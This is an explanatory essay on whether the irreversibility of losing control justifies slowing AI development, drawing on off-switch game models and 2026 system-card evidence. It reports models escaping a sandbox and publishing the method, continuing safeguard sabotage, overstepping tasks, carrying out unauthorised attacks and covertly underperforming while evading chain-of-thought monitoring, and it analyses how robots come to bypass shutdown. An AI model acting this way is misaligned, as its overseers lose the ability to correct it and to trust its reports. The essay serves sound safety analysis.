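# Irreversibility as a reason for caution when it is unknown whether more capable AI is safer

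## The argument and its premises

People usually want more evidence before an irreversible step than before a reversible one. Investors and environmental planners work by this rule, and some economists and AI researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). For example, a developer might have to choose between training a more capable AI model now and training it in two years, without knowing whether it will be safer or more dangerous than its current one. If the new model is safer, training it now provides the better system two years sooner, but if it is more dangerous, the developer may lose the power to switch it off. According to one argument, the developer should lean towards waiting despite this uncertainty.

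Capability is how well an AI system can carry out tasks and reach goals across many settings. As capability rises, a system may get better at intent-following, which means doing what the people in charge mean, even when their instructions are incomplete. It may also get better at resistance to correction, which means acting so that people cannot stop, change or retrain it. The net safety effect is the helpful effect of better intent-following minus the harmful effect of greater resistance to correction. The argument starts from the premise that we don't know whether this net effect is positive or negative.

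1. More capability improves intent-following.
2. More capability also raises a system's ability to resist correction, and perhaps its incentive.
3. Nobody knows whether the net safety effect is positive or negative.
4. The harm from resistance to correction can be irreversible.
5. The gains from better intent-following are recoverable: waiting postpones them and does not destroy them.
6. Waiting brings information about the danger, or protection against it.
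7. So developers should go slower than they would if they could undo both effects.

The irreversible harm in step 4 is loss of control, a state in which people can no longer stop or correct AI systems and cannot regain that power. This state is permanent by definition, but it is an open question whether resistance to correction would ever lead to it. Barnett, the co-founder of an AI start-up, doubts that it would in his post *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*. He expects AI systems with goals of their own to take jobs, trade and seek legal rights within existing institutions. Strictly, a harm is irreversible only if no later effort could undo it, and many real harms are only partly irreversible. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, an economic model of how fast to adopt a risky technology, give the example of language models in secondary schools, which may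 be impossible to withdraw even once it is clear that they harm learning, though a determined government could probably still withdraw them with effort.

### Two effects and an unknown sign

Barnett also argues for step 1. GPT-4 already seems to behave ethically, and checking an answer is usually easier than producing one, so people could train a model slightly smarter than themselves and then use it to help train the next one.

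Step 2 combines incentive with ability. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* describes three ways in which greater capability raises the risk from misalignment, a tendency to act against what developers or users intend. Stronger hidden reasoning makes a system more likely to come to work against its developers without anyone noticing. Companies give more capable systems more work, wider permissions and less supervision. A more capable system also has a better chance of succeeding if it tries to escape control. Wider permissions and greater skill raise the danger even when a system's aims are no worse than its predecessor's. Anthropic reported this pattern in 2026 for its model Claude Mythos Preview, attributing the risk to greater capability and new uses "rather than to any regression in their alignment".

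Redwood Research also gives rough guesses of the risk if developers take no special precautions. An AI that triples the speed of AI research would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. The equivalent chance is nearer 5% for an AI that speeds up research tenfold, and 25% for one that can only just fully automate it. Redwood describes these numbers as very uncertain. They cover only the harms, so they can't show whether the net effect is good or bad.

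Step 3 fairly describes the literature. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds it unclear whether current research on misalignment will suffice as systems grow more capable. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) argues for a design in which the same training process produces both accuracy and safety, and contrasts this with the older worry that capability amplifies misalignment. Its formal argument covers only one component, a system that predicts, so it shows that this amplification may not be inevitable, but not that the systems companies sell are free of it.

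Not knowing whether more capable AI is safer doesn't mean giving both possibilities even odds. A developer can have a prior (a probability assigned before new evidence) of 80% that the next model will be safer, and still worry about the other 20%. Steps 1 to 3 therefore favour neither speed nor delay. The case for delay rests on step 6 and on the contrast between lasting harm and postponed gains.

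### The premise that often goes unsaid

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio summarizes the argument by saying that it may be worth it to slow down, "find the cure for cancer a bit later", and invest in research on controlling the risks. The conclusion depends on investing in this research, which shorter versions of the argument often leave out.

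Suppose two years go by in which nobody learns anything about the danger or builds any protection. The developer then faces the same gamble at the same odds. If it trains the model, it has given up two years of gains and put off a possible disaster by two years. That delay is worth something to the people who live through those two years, but it makes the disaster no less likely. If the developer refuses again for the same reason, it will keep refusing, so the gains are lost for good and step 5 is false. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of work by the economist Joshua Gans, likewise argues that a pause is justified by what people can find out about the harms while it lasts. Where such learning is impossible, according to the summary, the only option is to push forward, unless one is really worried.

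Waiting may bring information that arrives with time whether or not anyone scales up the technology (learning by waiting). Other information arrives only by building or using the technology (learning by doing). If most of what matters is learned by doing, a pause teaches little. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), a Marginal Revolution blog post on Acemoglu and Lensman's paper, lists early adoption's contribution to learning first in its case for acceleration. It adds that a rival nation may have worse safety procedures and that a central regulator may make the technology riskier. Both objections concern who waits, since a developer that pauses alone may learn a good deal and still not control what happens next.

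The other candidate is protection. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the danger as a hazard, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. (A hazard of 1% a month adds up to about an 11% chance over a year.) Safety research lowers the hazard of every later model, so time spent on it can be worthwhile even if nobody learns whether the next model would have been dangerous. But extra time helps only to the extent that research turns it into protection, and Gan points out that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard.

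Quasi-option value is economists' term for the extra value of delaying an irreversible step when one may learn something in the meantime. It exists only if there is a real choice to make later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how firms adopt AI, repeats a warning from the management literature that waiting counts as an option only if the firm has a credible right to act later, a bounded downside and a meaningful decision still to make. A developer that will train a more capable model in two years regardless of what it learns has no such option.

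### Who makes the argument

The seven steps come from different sources. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) probably comes closest to stating the full argument. In its model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology without knowing whether it is good or bad, and can never scale back down. The firm learns both by doing and by waiting. Going slower preserves the chance to stop if bad news arrives, but delays the gains if the news is good. A short extension adds protection, since people can also use the time to reduce the technology's harms. This covers steps 3 to 7. The model doesn't explain why capability would improve both intent-following and resistance to correction, because it applies to any technology.

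Acemoglu and Lensman reach a similar conclusion in a different way. In their model, the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's capability, and some sectors of the economy cannot switch back to the old technology afterward. This gives even a risk-neutral planner a reason for caution. They also give a reason to believe step 5: when the technology makes output grow quickly, short delays have little effect on the total value of the future. Gan explicitly states step 2, that a more capable model is both more likely to pursue unintended goals and better able to escape control. But in Gan's model, danger rises with capability and the unknown is the productivity of safety research, so Gan needs no version of step 3.

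### What caution asks for, and how strongly

Koh and Sanguanmoo trace the worry back to the novelist Samuel Butler, who in 1872 wanted the progress of machines "jealously watched, and checked while we can still check it". Butler also recommended destroying the more advanced machines. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not, because they start from not knowing whether more capable AI is safer rather than from Butler's pessimism.

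One reading is "do not build". This removes the danger, but it fits badly with step 5 because the benefits forgone could not be recovered. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a plan for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe, concedes that AGI would harm nobody if it were never built, but objects that this would mean giving up massive benefits.

The seven steps most directly support the reading "build more slowly," which is Bengio's. This reading does not specify what the developer does with the extra time.

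The third reading is "keep the ability to stop". *The right way to regulate AI*, a column by Gans in the Oman Observer, recommends running small experiments while people can still limit the damage, and making AI adoption easier to reverse. This policy targets step 4 itself, since the more reversible people can make the use of AI, the less reason step 4 gives them to go slowly. It works better for schools and offices than for a system that resists correction, because such a system would take away the ability to stop.

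The argument also has a weak and a strong version. The weak version holds that a step people cannot undo should clear a higher bar than one they can. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* reports this as the standard result for business investment, where a firm facing uncertain returns and a cost it cannot recover should generally require more than a bare expected profit. Step 7 states the weak conclusion. It compares the right pace with the pace that would be right if everything were reversible, so it does not establish whether developers currently move too fast.

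The strong version of the argument holds that caution wins regardless of the size of the risks and benefits. You On AI Field Guide's *The Asymmetry of the Wager* attributes a principle of this kind to the philosopher Hans Jonas, for whom an improbable catastrophe takes priority over a probable but recoverable loss. Bengio comes close to this view when he asks people to make sure the probability of human extinction is infinitesimal, though he also says that a rational decision weighs pros against cons. The seven steps do not establish the strong conclusion. If the chance of losing control is tiny, the gains are large and waiting teaches little, a developer can accept every step and still go ahead almost at once. One can also object that the strong version would forbid nearly any new technology.

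### Directions without sizes

The argument is appealing partly because it seems to rely so little on theory. Much of the theory of advanced AI consists of idealised models, which many readers trust for the direction of an effect but not its size. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) summarises one example, a proof that under weak assumptions optimal agents tend to seek power. Real AI systems are not optimal agents, so the proof gives a reason to expect some tendency to seek power but no way to estimate its strength. Someone who reads the models this way can accept steps 1 and 2 without estimating the size of either effect, and still reach the weak conclusion.

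*AI Safety* (2024) imagines a climber who is bound to fall. Chalk would help her climb higher, and a fall from higher up is worse, so nobody should give her chalk. By the same reasoning, people should withhold a safety measure if it is certain to postpone an AI system's first failure until the system is more powerful, and failures are certain to be worse by then. The logic holds given those certainties. But if there is a decent chance that the chalk gets her safely to the top, the answer depends on how large that chance is and how much worse a higher fall would be. The example is particularly awkward for step 6, because protection that only delays a failure could make it worse.

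Whether a model supports slower or faster adoption can depend on the sizes of the quantities in it. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a faster-growing technology calls for slower adoption, but they assume that a disaster would do more damage than the technology produces. Without that assumption, faster growth can call for faster adoption. So models may support a somewhat slower pace without numerical estimates, but they need those estimates to support a specific delay, such as two years.

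Seven cases test the argument at different points. The off-switch game, a small mathematical model of a machine deciding whether to let a person switch it off, tests whether greater capability can make AI both safer and more dangerous (steps 1 and 2). The 2026 models Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra provide evidence on both effects and on whether it is still unknown which is larger (step 3). A dam in a wild canyon shows how irreversible harm becomes a reason to wait (step 4), and three economic models of AI adoption test whether we would learn anything by waiting (step 6). The philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper on when to build superintelligence challenges the claim that the gains are recoverable (step 5). The 2023 open letter calling for a pause tests whether the argument proves too much. The 2026 proposals to pace AI development address how much to slow down and by what means, which step 7 leaves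 open.

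## The off-switch game: one model in which capability cuts both ways

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine that can disable its own off switch would have a reason not to. They started from an old worry in AI research that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to stay on, since it can't reach the goal once it is off. Stuart Russell, a co-author, puts it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

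In the game, we can improve only the machine's knowledge of what the person wants and then calculate what follows. This makes the game a good test of the claims in steps 1 and 2 of the argument, that capability improves intent-following and also raises resistance to correction.

### Deferring to a human who never errs

A human and a robot play a single round ("robot" stands for any AI system). The robot is considering one action, such as booking a particular flight. The action has a value U to the human, positive if it would leave her better off and negative if it would leave her worse off. She knows U but can't write it down for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over it. The robot's goal is to get her the highest payoff it can. It moves first and has three options:

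- It can act at once, bypassing the switch. The human gets U.
- It can switch itself off. The human gets 0.
- It can defer, which means announcing the action and waiting. The human then either lets it go ahead, for U, or switches it off, for 0.

Suppose the human never makes a mistake. She allows the action when U is positive and blocks it when U is negative, so deferring yields whichever is larger, U or 0. Mathematicians write this as max(U, 0). The robot doesn't know U, so it compares averages, written E[...]. Acting is worth E[U] and switching off is worth 0, so the better of these is worth max(E[U], 0). Deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. Its average must therefore be at least as large as both E[U] and 0:

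E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

So deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better whenever the robot thinks the action might help or might do harm. If the robot would otherwise have acted, the advantage of deferring equals the probability of harm times the average harm when it occurs, because that is the harm the human would prevent. This advantage shrinks towards zero as the robot becomes more certain that the action is good.

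Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is the familiar result that free information never hurts a decision-maker. Here, the robot learns from the human's choice whether U is positive. If the switch went off at random, the robot would learn nothing from it and would have no reason to leave it working. The same inequality applies later to the dam, where the information comes from waiting.

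### Adding human error

Real people make mistakes, and deferring to them when they do leads to worse outcomes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs et al., 2017) gives a formula for the value of deferring that works for any beliefs and any error rate. It is the value of the good actions the human allows minus the harm of the bad ones she allows.

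Suppose a robot thinks an action is worth +2 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4, and the human it can defer to errs 5% of the time. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.40. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.95 × 2 − 0.4 × 0.05 × 2 = 1.10, so the robot defers. If the robot gets better at inferring preferences and becomes 98% sure the action is worth +2, acting is worth 1.92 and deferring 1.86, so it stops deferring.

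| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 | 1.10 | defers |
| 95% | 1.80 | 1.80 | indifferent |
| 98% | 1.92 | 1.86 | acts |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the robot defers as long as it is more likely to be wrong than the human is. After the improvement, it stops deferring because it now judges better than she does. Its goal has not changed, and it needs no desire to survive or escape control.

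The rise from 1.10 to 1.92 overstates the benefit to the human, because it covers only actions that the robot ends up favouring. Suppose that 60% of all proposed actions are good and that the robot can always become 98% sure one way or the other. It will carry out the roughly 60% of actions it favours and switch itself off for the rest, since asking about an action that is 98% likely to be bad mostly gives the human a chance to allow it by mistake. Over all cases she gets 1.16 on average, compared with 1.10 from the less perceptive robot that always asked, but she no longer takes part in any of the decisions.

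If the possible loss is 20 rather than 2, the robot that is 98% sure goes back to deferring, because deferring is now worth 1.84 and acting only 1.56. Deferring becomes the better choice once the possible loss exceeds about 5.2. So a robot that foresees a grave enough harm will defer to the human even when it is very confident, but this protects her only against harms the robot foresees.

A designer could try to keep the robot deferential by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this works but makes the robot less useful, and that the loss is steeper when it has more actions to choose from. They infer that incentives for oversight will probably be harder to create as AI systems face more complex decisions. Asking may also take up people's time. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes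 a penalty for both asking and overseeing. In one of its examples, an AI that asks about good proposals as well as doubtful ones lowers the joint payoff, partly because the human then blocks some of the good ones.

### When the robot's picture of human preferences is wrong

Losing the human's check did no harm in the example because the robot's 98% was accurate. If the robot is 98% sure but only 60% of the actions it is sure about are good, it still expects to gain 0.06 per action by not asking. Acting is actually worth 0.40 and asking would have been worth 1.10, so the human loses an average of 0.70 each time the robot acts without asking. The robot's calculation is correct given its beliefs, and the robot can't tell this case from the harmless one.

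Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied how such errors could arise. In their model, a human gives a series of orders, and the robot uses them to estimate how much she cares about different features of an outcome. It then does whatever its estimate favours, even if she ordered something else. If the robot considers the right set of features and she sometimes gives poor orders, the ideal robot of this kind does better than one that obeys blindly. As it learns, it serves her better and obeys her less, until it follows only the orders that are actually best. The worked example shows the same pattern, but here the robot gets its confidence from her orders.

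Milli and colleagues then gave the robot the wrong set of features. Irrelevant extra features made it obey more than it should have, though it still outperformed a blindly obedient robot. When features were missing, it obeyed too little and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. For example, a navigation system that accounts for time and fuel but not noise will treat an order to take the slow, quiet road as a mistake. More orders of this kind won't correct it, because it can't represent a preference about noise.

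They also proposed a safeguard. The robot obeys every order for a trial period and checks how well its model explains them. If the fit is poor, it keeps obeying. In simulations with a ten-order trial, this helped when features were missing from the model and did little harm when they weren't. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a case in which the safeguard fails. Suppose the robot's model treats two different actions as one, and the human always chooses the better of the two. The robot predicts her choices perfectly, passes the test and carries out the worse action from then on. If the better action was shutting down, it will permanently ignore shutdown orders.

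Carey's main example is a programming mistake. One action is worth either +2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. With 10% probability, a sign error makes the robot count the −50 as +54. A robot with this fault takes the risky action whatever the human orders. The human therefore loses 50 in 5% of games, which lowers her expected value by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so her expected value is negative however well she plays.

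Carey then adds safeguards:

- A shutdown button that the robot may choose to obey changes nothing, because the faulty robot is sure that the action is good.
- If engineers hard-code the robot to obey the button, the human can order the safe alternative and press the button if the robot does something else. She gets 1 when the robot works and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9.
- If the robot can also find a route that avoids the button, the faulty robot takes it, and the human again faces an expected loss.
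- If engineers reward the robot generously for shutting down, it shuts down even when it works properly and produces nothing of value.

The avoidance route matters for step 2. In the original off-switch game, the robot can disable the switch from the start, so capability affects only whether it has a reason to. In Carey's game, the faulty robot already has that reason, and the hard-coded button protects the human only until the robot gains one more option. The incentive and the ability to resist can therefore grow separately, and a robot that doesn't resist may lack either one.

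The theorem about deferring fails in these games because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about the human's preferences are sound. Carey argues that a designer who could guarantee this would hardly need an off switch, since the switch is meant to work when other assurances have failed. He recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system is faulty.

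The results of Milli and colleagues suggest that whether capability makes such errors rarer depends on the kind of capability. A system that learns to consider more of what people might care about moves towards the safe error of having too many features. A system that only becomes surer of its estimates within a fixed set of features moves towards the dangerous error. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues for the more hopeful possibility that broad training reduces such errors. He notes that the standard examples of AI systems learning the wrong goal mostly involve simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that learned to hoard keys instead of opening chests. When he asked a language model whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible reasons. Giving the right answer in conversation is weaker evidence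 than acting on it, but it suggests that modern systems at least have the relevant concepts.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, reached a related result for robots that learn from people's stated preferences. Such a robot will remain under a fallible human's supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what the human wants, which a standard neural network that outputs a single best guess does not do. They also propose giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority over any task, so that no amount of success at the task could justify evading it. This would remove the trade-off in the worked example, but the robot would sometimes obey a mistaken shutdown order. They concede that such a priority is hard to learn from preference data.

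### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The model so far assumes that the human knows everything relevant to her decision. But an AI system may see facts that its user doesn't, and a more capable system is likely to see more of them. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each player observe only part of the situation, and shows that the AI may then have reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human.

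In one of their examples, an AI assistant has some code that would delete files on the user's computer. The user knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
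|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code is worth running on average because the gain of 3 on version 1.0 outweighs the loss of 1 on version 2.0. If the assistant asked about it, the user would block it on version 1.0, where it works, and allow it on version 2.0, where it fails.

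The extreme cases are simple. If the human knows everything the AI knows, the AI can always defer at no cost. If the AI knows everything the human knows, it need never defer. An AI that had learned her preferences completely, and saw everything else she sees, would fit the second description. It is natural to expect a smooth passage between these extremes, with the AI deferring more as the human learns more or as the AI learns less. Garber and colleagues prove that this is false, using a variant with three versions of the operating system and two types of code:

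| User's system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the user sees only the first digit of the version number. The best plan is for the assistant to ask every time and for her to allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average of 1. If she sees the full number, she can do better by blocking code on 1.0 and allowing it on 1.1. That is right for code B but wrong for code A on both versions, and she can't see which type she has. Now that she knows more, the best plan is therefore for the assistant to defer to her less, running code A without asking and asking only about code B. This raises the average to 4/3.

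"The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game" has a similar example in which a less informed AI defers less. Letting the AI and the human communicate doesn't reliably increase deference either. If the AI can tell the human everything it sees, it can always defer, but in some games, allowing it one extra message makes it switch from always deferring to almost never deferring.

These examples show only that such reversals can happen, and Garber and colleagues leave open how common they are in practice. In these games, not asking is also best for the human, because both players have the same payoff. Not asking becomes worrying if that payoff leaves out some of what she wants, which Garber and colleagues think likely for most ways of writing preferences down. The examples still rule out a general claim that machines defer more when people are better informed or the machines are less informed, because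 even the direction of the effect depends on what each player knows.

### Machines with arbitrary goals

The robot in the off-switch game tries to do what the human wants, as far as it can tell. Some theorists have instead studied machines whose goals we know nothing about. The best-known result is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). The paper uses a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects a reward that depends on the state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the highest possible reward. The paper defines power roughly as how well an agent in a given state could do on average across many different reward functions.

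Suppose an agent can end up in one of four final states, one of which is being off, and cares only about its long-run reward. Each final state has a different reward. If we shuffle the rewards among the states in every way, "off" has the highest reward in a quarter of the shuffles. In the other three quarters, the agent does best by avoiding shutdown. With thousands of other final states, as in the video game Pac-Man, the agent does best by staying in play in nearly every shuffle. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. If one option leads to a larger set of final states than another, and the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one, then the option with the larger set is best in at least as many shuffles as the option with the smaller set.

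The theorem counts reward functions and doesn't give the probability that a real system will resist shutdown. Developers don't pick rewards at random, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good ones. The theorem also covers only optimal policies in finite environments. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold more widely, but they make no claim about when large AI systems might plausibly seek power.

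Tarsney (2025) asks how much such results let us predict in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He describes an agent's power as the range of outcomes, and of gambles over outcomes, that it can bring about. If one option offers everything another offers and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to take it. If the option expands that range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to take it. Staying on rather than off usually fits one of these descriptions. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and then there may be no fact about which option gives more power.

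Without knowing something about an agent's goals, we can't say which kind of influence it will seek. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and two kinds of influence over them. One lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one prefers to rule that one out, because it is then certain to get what it wants, whereas boosting an outcome would give it a 5/6 chance. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers to boost it, because that gives it a 1/2 chance rather than 1/3.

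Tarsney finds that the prediction is stronger for agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power, since the ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. An agent may also accept a small enough risk of a bad result for a chance at more power. This suggests one way for capability to increase the incentive to resist, since a stronger system may find an attempt worthwhile when a weaker one with the same goals would expect to fail and have little reason to try. Tarsney thinks that the theory may predict relatively little in a world with many competing powers, where seizing control takes a lot of resources and is likely to fail.

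Thorstad objects that these theorems fall well short of showing that AI will cause a catastrophe. An agent will not necessarily pursue power just because power would help it reach its goals, and it is even less certain to pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help most people reach their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. Thorstad is right about what the theorems prove, but the objection does not settle how likely an AI system is to have such other concerns. Tarsney, who defends a modest version of the power-seeking claim, explicitly leaves that question open too.

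### One round and invented numbers

Together, the models support steps 1 and 2 as claims about what can happen. Better knowledge of human preferences can help a system serve people but also remove its reason to accept their correction. Extra options can let a faulty system avoid a safeguard that used to work. The system doesn't have to be hostile for either to happen. But the models don't show that greater capability must have these effects, since a system that considers more of what people value, or foresees graver losses, may defer more.

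The off-switch game also doesn't establish how large these effects are. The 5% error rate and the 98% confidence in the worked example are invented, and small changes to them reverse the result. Researchers would need to measure actual systems, such as the 2026 models, to learn whether the next AI model will be more like the robot whose confidence is justified or the one whose confidence isn't.

The gap is wider for step 4. The off-switch game is a single round, so a robot that bypasses the switch can harm the human through one bad action but can't take away her next decision. We could enter a huge negative number for loss of control, much as Carey enters −50, but that would assume an irreversible harm without explaining how it comes about. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the model to many states, with the original game as the special case in which play ends after one decision. A longer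 game of this kind could represent an early act of resistance that makes later correction impossible. The power-seeking theorems cover many steps, but their permanent state is the machine's shutdown, and Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when a power-seeking machine would disempower others.

The human in the off-switch game also can't put the action off for two years and decide when she knows more. She can only allow it or block it. The game can therefore give a developer reasons to worry about a more capable system, but it can't show whether delay would help.

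## The Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra models: evidence on the two effects

AI companies now publish measurements that bear on both effects. Before releasing a model, Anthropic (which makes Claude) and OpenAI (which makes GPT) test how well it performs difficult tasks and how often it oversteps its instructions, then report the results in a document called a system card. Both companies released several models within a few months in 2026, so we can check how behaviour changed as capability rose.

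Most of these tests measure whether a model stays within the limits people have set for it, which is related to resistance to correction but not the same. A model that uses a password it should have left alone has exceeded those limits, but people can still switch it off.

### The best-aligned model and the riskiest

Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far on essentially every measure it had, meaning roughly that the model was the most likely to act as its developers and users intend. Anthropic also judged that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but may put clients in greater danger because people hire her for harder climbs in more remote places.

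The measurements mostly support the first claim. Attempts to get the model to help with misuse succeeded less than half as often as with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and the model did not refuse legitimate requests more often. Behaviour related to deception also fell by more than half. But in one external test, when testers started the model off with text in which it was already sabotaging its safeguards, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue the sabotage.

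The second claim rests partly on what happened when the model failed. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to break out of a secured computer and contact the researcher in charge. It succeeded, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Another early version, asked to stop one evaluation, took down every other user's similar evaluations despite warnings to be careful. Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving early versions. It saw no failures of the most severe kind in the final version.

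Both claims can be true because harm depends on how often a model fails and also on how much damage each failure does. Suppose an older model fails in 3% of tasks and each failure costs 1, in whatever unit we like. A newer model fails in only 0.3% of tasks, but it is more skilled and has wider permissions, so each failure costs 100. The average harm per task is the failure rate times the cost of a failure:

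- Older model: 0.03 × 1 = 0.03
- Newer model: 0.003 × 100 = 0.30

The newer model fails a tenth as often as the older one but does ten times as much harm over the same number of tasks. If each of its failures did ten times as much harm as one of the older model's, the two models would be equally harmful, and if each did less than that, the newer model would be safer. If the company trusts the newer model with five times as many tasks, the total harm is fifty times as high.

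In a separate risk report, Anthropic noted that Mythos Preview worked more autonomously than any earlier model. Its overall verdict was therefore in effect a judgement that the severity of failures and the use of the model had grown faster than the frequency of failures had fallen. This is hard to confirm because, although testers can count failures, the worst ones are rare and people try to stop them before their full effects occur.

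### Falling failure rates from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2

The sharpest fall in frequency was in a test where Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment). The models could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

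Capability rose over the same period. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the independent evaluator METR judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above its predecessor on tasks with checkable answers. These two trends could not have occurred together if greater capability always produced more overstepping.

Greater capability may not have caused the improvement, because Anthropic also changes its training methods between releases. Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, found fewer known software flaws than Mythos 5.2 in one test (81.3% against 89.6%), but its sandbox rate was almost the same, at 3.3%. This suggests that better training is the likelier cause, though one pair of models is weak evidence.

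The 3.1% failure rate may understate how often Mythos 5.2 would fail in real settings. The model voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict. If it had suspected a test in 90% of the scenarios and behaved perfectly in all of those, its failure rate in the rest would be 31%, not far below that of Mythos 5. The 90% is hypothetical, and suspicion may make little difference to what the model does. But OpenAI reports that awareness of being in a test has already influenced the results of alignment tests on current models and appears to grow with capability.

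Mythos 5 shows the risk of relying on any one set of tests. At its release, Anthropic ranked its behaviour roughly level with that of Claude Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview and ahead of all other earlier Claude models. It later scored 39% in the sandbox. It also took most of the 19 unsanctioned actions that the UK government's AI Security Institute recorded in cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). By the release of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic was reporting greater uncertainty because of incidents in such tests.

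### Three versions of Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares it with the company's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended harmful outcomes in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with a rule about when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Tried to get around a restriction after meeting it | 64% | 19% |
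| Attacked a forbidden target in very hard security exercises | 55.4% | 0% |

The second row matters because users get the rule by default. The rule cuts the older model's rate by more than half but barely changes Astra's, so the gap shrinks from more than fivefold to less than threefold. Some of the improvement in the first row was therefore already available with the older model, though with more interruptions.

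OpenAI also simulated how Astra would have handled more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour than its predecessor. This setting is the closest to everyday use, and the improvement is smaller than in any row of the table. OpenAI cautions that the zero in the last row doesn't establish that Astra would stay within every limit in other settings.

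The AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks on a simulated software supply chain, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026). So even the claim that failures became less frequent depends on which failures one counts.

Meanwhile, the potential damage grew. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

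Astra also became harder to monitor. OpenAI checks its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the text in which they reason before acting. Astra has more control over this text than its predecessor and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers told it to underperform on purpose, it could do so without detection. Transformer, an AI news site, quotes OpenAI as admitting that it would probably fail to catch such a covert attempt. Because the testers asked for the evasion, these tests measure Astra's ability to evade rather than its inclination. As in Carey's version of the off-switch game, a model can become more able to avoid a safeguard without becoming more inclined to.

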